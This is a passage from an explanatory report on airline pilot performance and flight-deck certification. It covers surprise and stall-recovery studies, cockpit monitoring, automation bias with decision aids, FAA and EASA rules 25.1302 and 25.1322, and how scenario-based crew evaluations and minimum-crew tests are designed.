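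*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured how much expected and unexpected stalls surprised pilots. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. They then faced an identical stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they thought they were about to experience a harmless illusion. Half faced the surprise version first. On a scale of 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one.

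The most important step in recovering from a stall is to lower the nose. When they expected the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots did this first, but only 6 did when it surprised them. Surprise also reduced the number who disconnected the autothrottle early enough (from 11 to 6), kept the nose down firmly and long enough (from 10 to 5), and used the trim to help (from 9 to 3). No pilot met more of these four criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall.

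All twenty pilots recovered both times without a dramatic loss of height. The criteria were strict, and many pilots missed some of them even when they knew what was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that fuller training might have made the pilots resistant to surprise.

The pilots' first response took an average of 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall and 4.1 seconds when they didn't. Part of this delay occurred because the researchers had distracted the surprised pilots by asking them to look away and rate how sick they felt. Boeing had assumed a response time of about four seconds for MCAS, so the surprised pilots would have come close to it on speed alone. But 14 of the 20 did not prioritize lowering the nose, which an assessment of reaction time alone would miss.

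### What observers see on ordinary flights

Pilots in a simulator know that something will probably go wrong. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied airline flights with no planned failures. Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from written procedures that he could see, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Each flight offers a huge number of opportunities to depart from procedure, so the rate per opportunity was probably well under 1 per cent.

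Only 18 per cent of the deviations were put right. Most of these depended on the two pilots. Captains corrected 64 and first officers 65, while air traffic controllers caught 17, the observer 11, flight attendants two and the aircraft's systems another two. The proportion varied enormously with the type of deviation:

| Deviation | Number seen | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Required cross-check left out | 113 | 1% |
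| Required callout late or left out | 211 | 6% |
| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 13% |
| Error with the flight management system | 40 | 40% |
| Aircraft systems set wrongly | 62 | 52% |
| Error on the panel that sets autopilot targets | 18 | 78% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews are more likely to correct deviations that are conspicuous or seem dangerous. A wrong autopilot setting can soon show up in the flight path. An omitted cross-check has no visible effect, but it removes a chance to catch a later error.

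Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 per cent. The observations could not show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were more reluctant to correct a captain. A safety assessment that assumes "the crew" will catch an error may therefore depend partly on a first officer's willingness to speak up.

Most of the deviations were harmless. When the crew forgot to call out that they were 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, for instance, the autopilot levelled off anyway. In a detailed sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of the 518 deviations had no discernible consequence, but 44 led to an unwanted condition, such as a wrong speed or a badly set system. Of the 11 unstable approaches on the 60 flights, eight were still unstable below the height at which the airline required crews to abandon such an approach.

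Dismukes and Berman cite higher correction rates from other research: 36 per cent in safety audits of airline flights and 63 per cent in a simulator study. They think their own figure is lower partly because Berman recorded trivial deviations and partly because simulators don't reproduce all the pressures of airline work. One observer cannot see everything, and these were errors by people, not machines. Even so, a safety assessment relies on the monitoring pilot when the automation goes wrong.

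### Wrong advice from a machine

An alerting system reports a fault, while a decision aid also suggests what to do. Some newer aids use machine learning, in which engineers fit software to examples instead of writing all its rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on AI systems.

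*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001) reports one of the clearest experiments with pilots, though it did not involve machine learning. Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the command display did more harm.

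Pilots with bad advice should have been able to ignore it and perform as well as the unaided group, but they did worse. This is a serious problem for the argument that advice is safe because the pilot can reject it. Such an aid may still do more good than harm overall if it is right often enough.

In a more recent experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues had 32 professional pilots choose where to divert a flight. They compared an aid that recommended airports with one that supplied relevant information throughout the flight. This continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions. The main findings concern how pilots reached a decision, so they don't show how often pilots catch bad recommendations.

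Designers often hope that explanations will help people spot bad advice. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 200 people, reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). Explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance for the hardest ones. The participants were not pilots, but the problem seems to apply in a cockpit. A pilot can easily reject a recommendation to land at an airport she knows is closed, but she would find it much harder to judge a ranking that depends on the weather at six airports an hour from now.

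### The person, the machine and both together

To find out whether a team works better than its members, researchers have to measure the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Few of these experiments come close to measuring all three.

| Experiment | Person alone | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues: gauge faults, 24 non-specialists | High detection in manual practice | 72% of faults caught, on average | About 81% with consistent automation, 95% with alternating |
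| Skitka and colleagues: events the aid failed to announce, students | 97% | None, by design | 59% |
| Sarter and Schroeder: icing, 27 pilots | Baseline | Not tested | Better than baseline with accurate information, worse with inaccurate |
| Mosier and colleagues: false fire message, 25 pilots | Not tested | Wrong, by design | Virtually all shut down the engine |

The combined figures for the gauge experiment are a rough calculation. Across the two levels of reliability, the routine caught 72 per cent of the faults, leaving 28 per cent for the person. If people catch 33 per cent of the remainder, the total is:

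72 + (28 × 0.33) = about 81 per cent

If people catch 82 per cent of the faults that the automation misses, the two together catch about 95 per cent of all faults. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people and automation did better together when the automation's reliability varied. By the same arithmetic, the better of the consistent routines, which caught 87.5 per cent of the faults alone, would catch only about 92 per cent together with its inattentive supervisor. A team can therefore catch more faults with a less reliable machine, though nobody would deliberately install an unreliable system in an airliner to keep the pilots attentive.

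The table also shows that pairing a person with a machine can help or hurt detection, so it is too simple to say that the pilot adds a layer of safety. In the gauge experiment, people caught faults that the machine had missed. In the student experiment, people with the aid missed events they would probably have caught without it. Both effects can occur in the same system. None of these experiments measured all three arrangements for a full airline crew, which is the evidence an assessor would most want.

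### What makes detection more likely

A failure alert helps only if it is correct. Students missed many events that their aid did not report, and professional pilots acted on a false fire warning. An alert can therefore help pilots miss fewer failures but also lead them to act on ones that haven't happened. Pilots need an independent way to check the alert, and they also need a reason to check, which is hard to provide when the alert has always been right before.

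Workload has the clearest effect. In the 1993 experiments, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do and poorly when they had two other tasks to do at the same time. Similarly, on one of Berman's flights, a crew busy planning a route around bad weather did not notice a message about the fuel system.

The effect of time is harder to isolate. Parasuraman's participants had ten seconds to catch a fault, and some might have caught it in twenty. A pilot with more time has more chances to look at the right display, but Air France 447 crashed even though its crew had longer than that.

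Training helps in some circumstances. Landman (2018) divided twenty airline pilots into two groups and gave one group less predictable and more varied training scenarios. That group did better in a later surprise test, though not in the ordinary tests. Regular pilot checks have to be standardised, which makes them fairly predictable, so a pilot can perform well in them and still struggle when the same problem occurs unexpectedly.

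What pilots practise also affects how they respond to a surprise. In another experiment, Landman (2023) trained two groups of twenty airline pilots to recover from stalls. One group let the stall develop past the alarms, while the other had to recover immediately. In a surprise test, pilots who had let the stall develop lowered the nose less aggressively and felt under more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers concluded that pilots benefited from experiencing the whole progression of a stall, even though this departed from the usual procedure.

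The evidence on training is less encouraging for automation bias. Students who learned specifically about the bias made fewer omission errors, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. The industry has also developed routines for pilots to collect themselves after a shock. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one of these routines in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. Interviews can show whether pilots find a method useful, but not how many more failures pilots would catch with it.

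### Why these rates don't belong in a fault tree

A fault tree requires the probability that a crew will fail to prevent a particular outcome of a particular fault. Most of these experiments measured something else, so their percentages can't simply be entered beneath the AND gate for the fuel fault. Landman's 2017 experiment alone could supply two very different failure rates, depending on what counts as failure. Of the 20 surprised pilots, 14 didn't lower the nose first, but all 20 recovered.

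The failures were also far more frequent than in real flying. People with the better consistent routine had to catch two missed faults every ten minutes, or twelve an hour. The fuel fault occurs 5 times per million flight hours, or once every 200,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet it once in 250 years on average. Someone who has just seen several failures and has volunteered for an experiment about automation will probably be more alert than a pilot who has never seen one and doesn't expect to.

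Other differences could work in the opposite direction. Students lack a professional's knowledge, and missing a fault on a computer screen puts no one in danger. Many experiments tested people alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots and established procedures. These biases do not reliably cancel out, and no one knows how large each one is. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If 6 pilots in 20 respond correctly, the true proportion could reasonably be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

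Engineers can still use this evidence to challenge the assumption that pilots will succeed, which the guidance on pilot credit allows. An assessor needs only good reason to think that qualified pilots sometimes make such errors, not an exact failure rate. Landman's pilots were working airline pilots who had practised the recovery shortly before the test, which few crews in service would have done. Most still did not begin by lowering the nose when the stall surprised them.

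The experiments also suggest that it is fairly reasonable to expect a crew to respond to a correct and prominent alert with one familiar action during a quiet part of the flight. It is much less reasonable to expect them to notice an unannounced fault in a system that has never failed before, or to reject a plausible but false alert while they are busy with something else, so those assumptions need the most scrutiny.

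## Showing that a flight deck suits its crew

The manufacturer of an airliner chooses its displays and alerts, and under 25.1302 it must show that they suit the people who will fly the aeroplane. The rule covers the systems and equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. The manufacturer has to show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended function. It must consider each item both alone and with the rest of the flight deck, since two displays that are clear separately can give conflicting information.

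### The four paragraphs of the rule

Paragraph (a) requires controls and information for every task. Cessna feared that it would have to describe every function of a flight management computer in the flight manual. In its final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA replied that crews need only the necessary information, and that the installed systems should provide it.

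Paragraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear, unambiguous and as precise as the task demands. Too much precision is also a fault, because extra digits make a display harder to read. Pilots must be able to reach a control quickly if they need it urgently or often, while a rarely used one can be deeper in a menu. When safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to see the effects of their actions, so they can catch their mistakes.

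Paragraph (c), which matters most for automation, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene. The FAA's companion circular, AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), explains that pilots should know what a system is doing and why, but needn't know its computer code. If a controller assigns a new altitude, for example, the crew needs to know which mode is active, which ways of changing altitude are available, how to select one and how to tell whether it is working.

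The San Francisco accident shows how (b) and (c) differ. The display showed the autothrottle's new mode, but the pilot didn't expect the autothrottle to stop maintaining his speed in that mode.

Paragraph (d) starts from the fact that good crews using good equipment still make errors. As far as practicable, the design must help them manage those errors in at least one of four ways:

- It lets the crew detect the error or recover from it.
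- It makes the effects obvious and still allows a safe flight and landing.
- It discourages the error, for instance with a guard over a switch or a request for confirmation.
- It prevents the effects through system logic that detects and corrects the error.

"Practicable" covers both cost and use in flight. An engine shutdown switch with too many guards would prevent accidental shutdowns but could delay a crew with an engine on fire.

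The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the rule to favour designs that keep pilots actively involved, arguing that involved pilots detect failures better. The monitoring experiments give this some support. But the FAA declined to require active involvement with every system because that could add a lot of work.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes a trained crew, and the design doesn't have to compensate for poor training or lack of experience. The rule also isn't meant to deal directly with habits from other aircraft. Cessna had pointed out that pilots understand the same equipment differently depending on what they flew before. At Nagoya, the captain may have expected to overpower the autopilot because he could on the 747. An applicant could treat a mistake like that as a training problem, although the habit is easy to foresee.

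Paragraph (d) also excludes errors of skill in flying by hand, which the authorities consider adequately covered by other rules. This exclusion would probably apply to the Air France pilot's handling of the stall, but it would not apply to the lack of a clear indication that the airspeeds disagreed.

The European text assumes that the crew acts in good faith. The American version in the eCFR instead explicitly excludes malicious acts, recklessness, and errors that result from violence or threats. The FAA says the intent is the same. A deliberate error can still count, as when pilots ignore a valid alert because they think it is a nuisance. An early European draft excused applicants from considering crews who disregard alerts, unless the design contributed. The FAA objected to the passage containing this exclusion, and EASA removed it.

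Many projects are modifications of existing aeroplanes, and a minor change to the flight deck doesn't make the rule apply to a type certified before the rule took effect. EASA's reviewers thought this departed significantly from the rule's original intent and recommended further work on it.

### Planning the evidence

The European and American guidance set out nearly the same procedure. The applicant begins by listing the systems and features that pilots use and relating each one's intended function to the crew's tasks. The description has to be specific. It should state what the pilots will decide or do with the information, what else they will need to consult, and whether they will need abilities beyond those that the licensing and training rules require. Saying that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, because a terrain map and a speed indicator both do that.

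This step can reveal tasks that nobody meant to create. When the FAA commented on the European draft, it noted that automating a function changes the crew's tasks and may add new ones, rather than simply moving work from the crew to the machine.

The applicant then judges each feature by its novelty, complexity and integration. A feature can be novel because it uses new technology or because it uses an old system in a new way that changes what the crew does. Complexity is judged from the pilot's point of view, so a knob with several functions may be complex even if its electronics are simple. Integration is the degree to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect the crew. A feature that is novel but simple will probably need less scrutiny than one that is novel and complex.

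Next, the applicant identifies which requirements apply to each feature and chooses a means of compliance for each requirement, meaning the kind of evidence it will offer. Features that are more novel, complex or integrated should receive deeper scrutiny. Severity also matters, and EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* says that designers should prevent crew actions that could have hazardous or catastrophic results, or make the crew sufficiently aware of the danger.

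The applicant writes all this into a certification plan and agrees it with the authority. An evaluation can earn "certification credit" if the authority agrees that it will form part of the proof. Both authorities encourage applicants to start these discussions early, while an unacceptable feature is still cheap to change.

### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is similarity to equipment that an authority has already approved. It takes little effort to gather, and a good service record reflects how ordinary crews have used the equipment on routine flights. But similarity can mislead when the rest of the flight deck is different. Two features that worked well on separate aeroplanes may confuse pilots when they appear side by side. Bombardier complained that the European proposal would reward manufacturers for keeping old systems with poor human factors instead of replacing them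 and facing more scrutiny. The incentive is real, although the FAA insisted that familiar features must comply too.

Analysis uses drawings, calculations and task descriptions. Engineers can check the size of every letter, the reach to every control and every route from one mode to another, including combinations that a simulator session would never cover. But the analyst has to imagine what the crew will think. The FAA doesn't accept analysis alone as evidence that a new type of control will work in conditions such as turbulence, and requires tests.

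Pilots can use the equipment in both evaluations and tests. CATA, a group in which the Brazilian, Canadian, European and American authorities resolve technical differences, distinguishes the two in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018). An evaluation may use equipment that only partly represents the final design, whereas a test uses "conformed" equipment, which has been officially checked against the design.

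An evaluation can therefore take place early enough to influence the design. Its results are useful as long as the equipment is realistic in the respects that matter. A cockpit used to check whether pilots can reach a switch needs the right dimensions but not finished electronics. Boeing's 737 MAX simulator was not realistic enough, because its trim wheel took too little force to turn.

A test avoids most of these doubts about the equipment, but it comes late, when changes cost most and there is pressure to accept what has been built. Some failures also can't be simulated in flight, so a less realistic bench or simulator may be the only place to study them. Honeywell thought the European guidance was biased towards expensive, highly realistic equipment, sometimes inappropriately. Honeywell had a point, since an accurate simulator helps little if the scenario leaves out the other alerts a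 real failure would trigger.

### What alerts must do

A separate rule, 25.1322, covers alerts. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and determine what to do, if anything. The crew must be able to detect and understand the alert in all foreseeable circumstances, including when several alerts occur together. The alert must disappear once the abnormal condition has ended.

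The rule ranks alerts by urgency:

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour of a visual alert |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Be aware, and possibly respond afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Where necessary, the system must rank the alerts within each class. Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence the attention-getting part unless it has to be continuous.

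Designers must also minimise false and nuisance alerts. If an alert often sounds for no good reason, a crew may reasonably start to ignore it, and the FAA says that this is one of the design deficiencies 25.1302 is intended to address. It is harder to protect a crew from a false alert when the system is almost always right, as with the fire message in the automation bias experiment. Both rules can help by requiring clear information for a cross-check, but they can't ensure that the pilots look at it.

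### An autopilot that changes mode by itself

Suppose a controller tells a crew to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to stay clear of other traffic. The pilot selects that rate on the autopilot. As the air gets thinner, the engines can no longer sustain that rate without the aeroplane losing speed. The autopilot changes mode by itself, holding the speed and letting the climb rate fall to 900 feet per minute.

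The change protects the aeroplane from a stall, but if nobody notices it for two minutes, the aeroplane will be lower than the crew expects by:

(1,500 − 900) × 2 = 1,200 feet

That is more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers commonly keep between airliners.

The applicant first describes the function, which is to hold a selected climb rate unless the speed falls too low. The crew's tasks are to meet the controller's instruction, monitor the climb, and tell the controller if the aeroplane can't comply. The function may not be novel, since autopilots have changed modes like this for years. But it involves the autopilot, engines, speed limits and displays, and the pilot can see the same selection produce two different results. It therefore deserves fairly close scrutiny.

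The applicant then considers what could go wrong. A plan for the feature might include these entries:

| Foreseeable error | What the design should provide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew doesn't notice the change | The new mode's name where both pilots normally look, with a cue that draws attention to it | Evaluation with crews during a busy climb |
| A pilot sees "1,500" on the selection panel and thinks it still applies | A clear sign that the selected rate is no longer active | Analysis of every display state, then evaluation |
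| The crew notices but doesn't understand why, and selects 1,500 again | Behaviour that pilots can predict, and feedback that the rate is unavailable | Evaluation, with questions afterwards about what the pilots thought was happening |
| The crew can't quickly choose another mode or take over | Controls that are easy to find and work as expected | Evaluation, then a test on the final equipment |

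The first three entries mainly concern clear information and predictable behaviour, and the last concerns intervention. All four also relate to error management. A separate rule for autopilots, 25.1329, requires an indication of the current mode and of changes to it, and the position of a selector switch doesn't count as one.

A small change of text would be a weak solution, because airline pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed automatic mode changes. A loud warning would be harder to miss, but it would become a nuisance if it sounded during many routine climbs. The applicant might choose a brief flashing box around the new mode and keep the caution for when speed continues to fall. The applicant could rely on similarity for the lettering, but not for the pilots' understanding of the mode unless they had used the same logic before.

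Suppose five crews fly the evaluation. Four notice the change within seconds, and the fifth finds out only when the controller asks about the climb. The applicant should investigate and may well improve the cue. But the rule doesn't specify how many crews must notice, or how soon.

Even if all five crews noticed the change, the result would be limited evidence. If 1 crew in 10 would miss it, the chance that all five notice it is still 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

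### Why the rule is about design features

The rule's drafters had considered making crew error its main subject. European and American authorities set up a working group in autumn 1999 to examine how certification dealt with crew error. In 2001, while the group was still working, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor in this field, issued an interim policy. Authorities applied it to new designs such as the Airbus A380 through special conditions. The working group identified 33 important deficiencies in the existing rules and guidance, and delivered its final report in June 2004.

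EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004) describes how the group tried for over a year to write a rule that required applicants to address crew error directly. Such a rule would have matched the findings of accident studies and covered any bad design that led to error. But part of the draft would have required applicants to prove that errors could not occur. The draft also seemed to regulate crews rather than equipment, and to invite probability calculations for which there was no agreed method. The group worried that designers would come to see pilots mainly as a source of errors.

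The group chose to list design features known to affect error, and kept some of the original approach in paragraph (d). Applicants and authorities can at least inspect a control or display together. But EASA acknowledged that the list may be incomplete, so a design could have every listed feature and still mislead its crew in a new way.

### How the authorities settled their differences

Before the United States adopted the rule, Cessna warned that the criteria were subjective and would lead to disagreements between authorities. The FAA replied in 2013 that the lack of criteria caused disagreements, and that the rule and its guidance would reduce them. In April 2018, the authorities opened a work item because they were interpreting the rule differently, even though their texts were harmonised.

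Authorities differed over when to give credit for evaluations. In Europe, applicants did most of the work during development and could earn credit along the way. Some other authorities were reluctant to give credit for evaluations on unfinished equipment, and the FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the final version. Both positions are reasonable, since early findings are easier to act on but the product may change afterwards. In extreme cases, however, everything depended on a single evaluation at the end.

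The authorities also found that some applicants still looked mainly at workload. A crew can have plenty of time and still misunderstand a mode, so a low workload score doesn't show that a design is usable. EASA was also concerned that manufacturers' research methods, including how they observed and interviewed pilots, could bias the results.

The four authorities signed an agreed paper in June and July 2022. According to CATA, a single test at the end is generally not acceptable. Applicants can earn partial credit from earlier tests if they know how the equipment differs from the final design and show that the differences don't affect the results. Workload ratings alone can't establish compliance. Nor can questionnaires that pilots fill in themselves, because pilots don't notice all their own errors. The minimum number of crews ranges from three to five, but applicants are advised to use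 as many as practicable.

If the authority responsible for a project endorses this approach, the others will accept it, though they can still ask for more if they find it wouldn't satisfy their own rules. The paper includes a sample table linking tasks and possible errors to evidence. In its example, one weather display on the flight deck reaches 300 nautical miles and another only 100, which might confuse the crew. The agreement makes the evidence more consistent, but it doesn't set a level of performance that crews must reach.

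### The missing pass mark

In its comments on the European proposal, Cessna asked how anyone could demonstrate or quantify "clear and unambiguous", and whether one demonstration would be enough or applicants would need statistically significant results. It also pointed out that the designers and authorities who designed and approved equipment involved in past accidents had presumably thought it was clear.

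EASA replied that this was why applicants needed a structured method that did not rely on one person's judgement. It revised the guidance to explain the process better but did not set a required success rate. Cessna also wanted a list of the errors applicants should expect. EASA refused because no list could cover every design, technology and operating environment, so each project would have to agree on its own list.

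EASA applied similar reasoning when the FAA suggested defining clear information partly as information that does not contribute to confusion or dangerous errors. EASA rejected the addition because nobody can prove the absence of all confusion, and it removed the same phrase from the guidance on controls. The draft also advised applicants to set pass or fail criteria for evaluations where appropriate. EASA deleted the list containing that advice after Honeywell criticised the list as confusing and inconsistent.

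The regulators had good reasons not to set a general limit on error rates. A single limit would make little sense for errors as different as briefly misreading a weather display and shutting down the wrong engine, and three to five crews are too few to verify a demanding limit. The structured method also has an advantage over a pass mark, because observers can learn from a hesitation or a misunderstanding even when the crew completes the task.

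These are weaker reasons against setting a target for a particular task. The FAA mentions success criteria for showing that a design has dealt with a human factors issue, so applicants and authorities can already agree such targets. For the autopilot, they could agree before the test that every crew must notice the mode change within 30 seconds, by which time the aeroplane would be 300 feet below its expected height. If one crew then took two minutes, the applicant couldn't decide afterwards that two minutes was good enough. Five successes would still not show how often crews in service would fail.

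## Testing the crew and the flight deck together

The most direct way to find out how pilots will handle a new flight deck is to give several crews the same flight, make something go wrong, and watch how they respond. Specialists call this a scenario-based evaluation.

An applicant may assess the crew and flight deck together in an evaluation during development or in a formal test on the final equipment. The FAA's official generally doesn't attend development evaluations but does attend the formal tests. Both can count towards certification if the authority agrees.

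### Writing the scenarios

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether crews will cope with the fuel fault, in which they must close a valve before too much fuel drains into a tank the engines can't use. Its specialists first write down what they expect the pilots to do: notice the alert, find the checklist, close the correct valve and divert. They then design a flight that might lead a crew to act differently. The guidance in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* suggests using events such as a system failure, a controller's request or bad weather to bring out errors and misunderstandings.

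Tests should also combine failures. Airliners may depart with certain equipment not working if a document called the minimum equipment list allows it. FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993) recommends starting many scenarios with such a departure and adding a probable malfunction. The fuel-fault flight might leave with one electrical generator out of service. A storm closes the destination, a controller offers a new route, and the fuel alert comes on while one pilot is typing the route into the computer. The simulator should also produce any other alerts the real fault would set off. Boeing's simulator did not do this for MCAS.

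The applicant rehearses the scenario to check that it is realistic, then keeps it the same for every crew.

### Choosing the pilots

A manufacturer's own test pilots are the obvious candidates for these tests because they are available, know how to assess a flight deck, and may at first be the only people qualified to fly a new aeroplane. Many have flown a wide range of types and helped to design the one under test.

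Test pilots' knowledge of the aircraft makes them good at finding faults but a poor sample of airline pilots. A test pilot who has worked on the fuel system for two years will know what a fuel alert means before she finishes reading it, while an airline pilot may have learned the system in a short course and never seen the alert since. Test pilots also learn to predict how airline pilots will respond, but the trial is supposed to check those predictions. EASA wants company test pilots who take part to behave like airline pilots, though they probably can't set aside what they know.

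After the 737 MAX accidents, a committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process recommended tests with multiple failures and with pilots who represent the eventual users. The authorities already wanted representative pilots but had given little detail on how to choose them. GAMA's white paper *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) offers a method. For development work, its example order of preference puts development test pilots first and airline pilots last, unless the aim is to check assumptions about users. For certification, it puts airline pilots first and development test pilots last. A test pilot who helped develop the design or prepare the scenarios should not be a participant.

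GAMA recommends including both captains and first officers, with some pilots who have about the minimum hours needed to fly the type and some who have more than 3,000 hours. Where practical, the pilots should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. The two pilots in a crew should work for the same airline, so that differences in procedure don't confuse the result. If the test concerns reach, some pilots should be close to 5 feet 2 inches tall and others close to 6 feet 3.

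The white paper keeps CATA's range of three to five crews, and suggests more than three for features that need close scrutiny. EASA's text refers instead to three to five "flight crew members", which, read literally, could mean only two crews. Even five crews provide only ten pilots, too few to include one for each of the twelve combinations of two experience levels, two ranks and three language backgrounds.

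Testing with airline pilots can be difficult. They cost money, they may work for a customer who shouldn't yet see the design, and repeated simulated failures can tire them or shake their confidence. They might also learn a response that would be wrong in the aeroplane they normally fly. GAMA therefore lets applicants use substitutes, such as company pilots who used to fly for airlines, if the authority agrees. The advice is voluntary, was written by manufacturers, and in large part applies only "where practical". An applicant short of time could follow it and still test mostly its own employees.

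### What the crews are told

The crews need enough training that nobody can blame a mistake on the lack of it, and they receive the draft manuals and checklists in advance. But the training must not reveal the scenario. If an instructor spends half a morning on the fuel alert, the pilots will expect to see it.

At the briefing, the crews learn the schedule and who will be watching. The organisers explain that they are assessing the flight deck, not the pilots. They don't reveal the failures or ask the crews what they think of the scenarios beforehand.

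In the simulator, the pilots wear headsets, talk to a simulated controller and divide their duties as they would on an airline flight. Observers keep quiet and don't step in when the pilots make mistakes. A simulator can repeat the same weather and radio calls for every crew, but EASA considers a real flight better for some purposes, especially measuring workload.

If the applicant is interested in only one pilot's duties, the same colleague may sit in the other seat every time. GAMA calls this person a confederate and allows them to know the script. This gives the organisers more control, but the trial can't show whether two unprepared pilots would catch each other's mistakes.

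### What the observers record

The authorities want observers to record what the crew did and then ask about what they couldn't see. Each measure has a weakness:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and recoveries | Who made a mistake, who noticed it, and how they put it right | Misunderstandings that happened to do no harm |
| Response time | How long the crew took to notice or act | Whether a quick response came from understanding or luck |
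| Eye tracking | Where a pilot looked, and when | Whether the pilot took in the information |
| Workload scales | How demanding the task felt | Errors the pilot never noticed |
| Debriefing | What the pilots intended and believed | Details they have forgotten or reconstructed |

Observers also note hesitation, odd strategies and remarks between the pilots. A pilot who closes the correct valve after saying "I think it's this one" has succeeded, but the label may need improving.

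The debriefing should avoid leading questions. A pilot asked "Did you see the fuel alert?" may just say yes, but an open question such as "What was happening at that point?" lets him explain that he thought the fuel was leaking. A video of the cockpit and its displays helps to check pilots' accounts, which can be wrong. Pilots in the false fire experiment remembered signs that had never appeared.

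### Who judges the result

The applicant's specialists examine each error and record its consequences, its possible causes, whether anyone caught it, and whether the simulator might have contributed. They then recommend a change to the design, a change to procedures or training, both, or no action. Training is often the cheapest fix, so an applicant has an incentive to class a design problem as a training problem.

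The authority decides whether the design complies. In the United States, it may delegate that decision to approved company employees, including test pilots. So the same company can write the scenarios, recruit the pilots, interpret their mistakes and, in some cases, approve the result. As safeguards, CATA's agreed approach requires the authority to approve how the applicant selects crews and allows it to attend the rehearsals. EASA can also check the video.

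### Showing that the crew is large enough

Pilots who understand every display may still have too much to do. Rule 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (1964), requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given each member's workload, how easy the controls are to use, and the kind of flying the aeroplane will do.

*Appendix D to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the criteria and lists six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

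The appendix also lists ten factors that affect workload:

1. how accessible and simple the controls are
2. how conspicuous the instruments and warnings are, and whether they direct the crew to the right action
3. the number, urgency and complexity of procedures
4. the mental and physical effort needed in normal flight and in emergencies
5. how much monitoring the systems need en route
6. tasks that take a crew member away from their station
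7. how far automation isolates failures without the crew's help
8. the communication and navigation workload
9. emergencies that may lead to others
10. the incapacitation of one pilot, where the operating rules require at least two

An applicant can begin with a timeline analysis, which divides the time tasks take by the time available. If a pilot has 45 seconds of work to do in a minute, the workload is 75 per cent. The FAA says there is no absolute standard for interpreting these figures, but they help in comparing a new flight deck with an existing one. The method suits visible actions such as pressing buttons, but a pilot who spent twenty seconds deciding which fuel gauge to believe would appear idle.

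In *Flight Crew Workload Evaluation Based on the Workload Function Distribution Method*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2017) divide the usual workload measures into rating scales, task performance, and bodily signs such as heart rate. All have limitations, so they tried counting how many of the six functions a pilot was performing. Performing one or two seemed to make no difference to workload, but performing three or more did. The count is closely tied to the rule, but it doesn't show how difficult each function is.

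The final decision on crew size has to wait until experienced, qualified pilots have flown the aeroplane. The FAA strongly recommends including airline pilots, and wants the tests to use realistic routes, weather, traffic and working days. Pilots complete questionnaires, while observers note errors, missed radio calls and trouble with checklists. The ratings are coarse and usually comparative, such as whether a task is harder than in a similar aeroplane already in service. To accept the crew size, the certification team must reach a consensus that properly trained pilots can do all the work.

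The applicant must also show that the remaining crew can land safely if one pilot becomes incapacitated at any point in the flight. The FAA cites accident data from January 1980 to July 1989 that include 51 cases of incapacitation on airline flights. The other pilot recovered the aircraft normally in all of them. In commuter and charter flying, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

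The design has usually fixed the crew size by the time these trials begin. The FAA says the trials are meant to corroborate the applicant's workload predictions. If they uncover a problem, the applicant will probably redesign a system or redistribute the work rather than add a pilot. The trials can therefore show that two pilots can do the job, but they don't measure how much safer or less safe a different number would be.

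### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an applicant goes well beyond the usual minimum and puts twenty crews through the fuel fault. All twenty close the valve in time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* crews will all succeed is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with twenty successes, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

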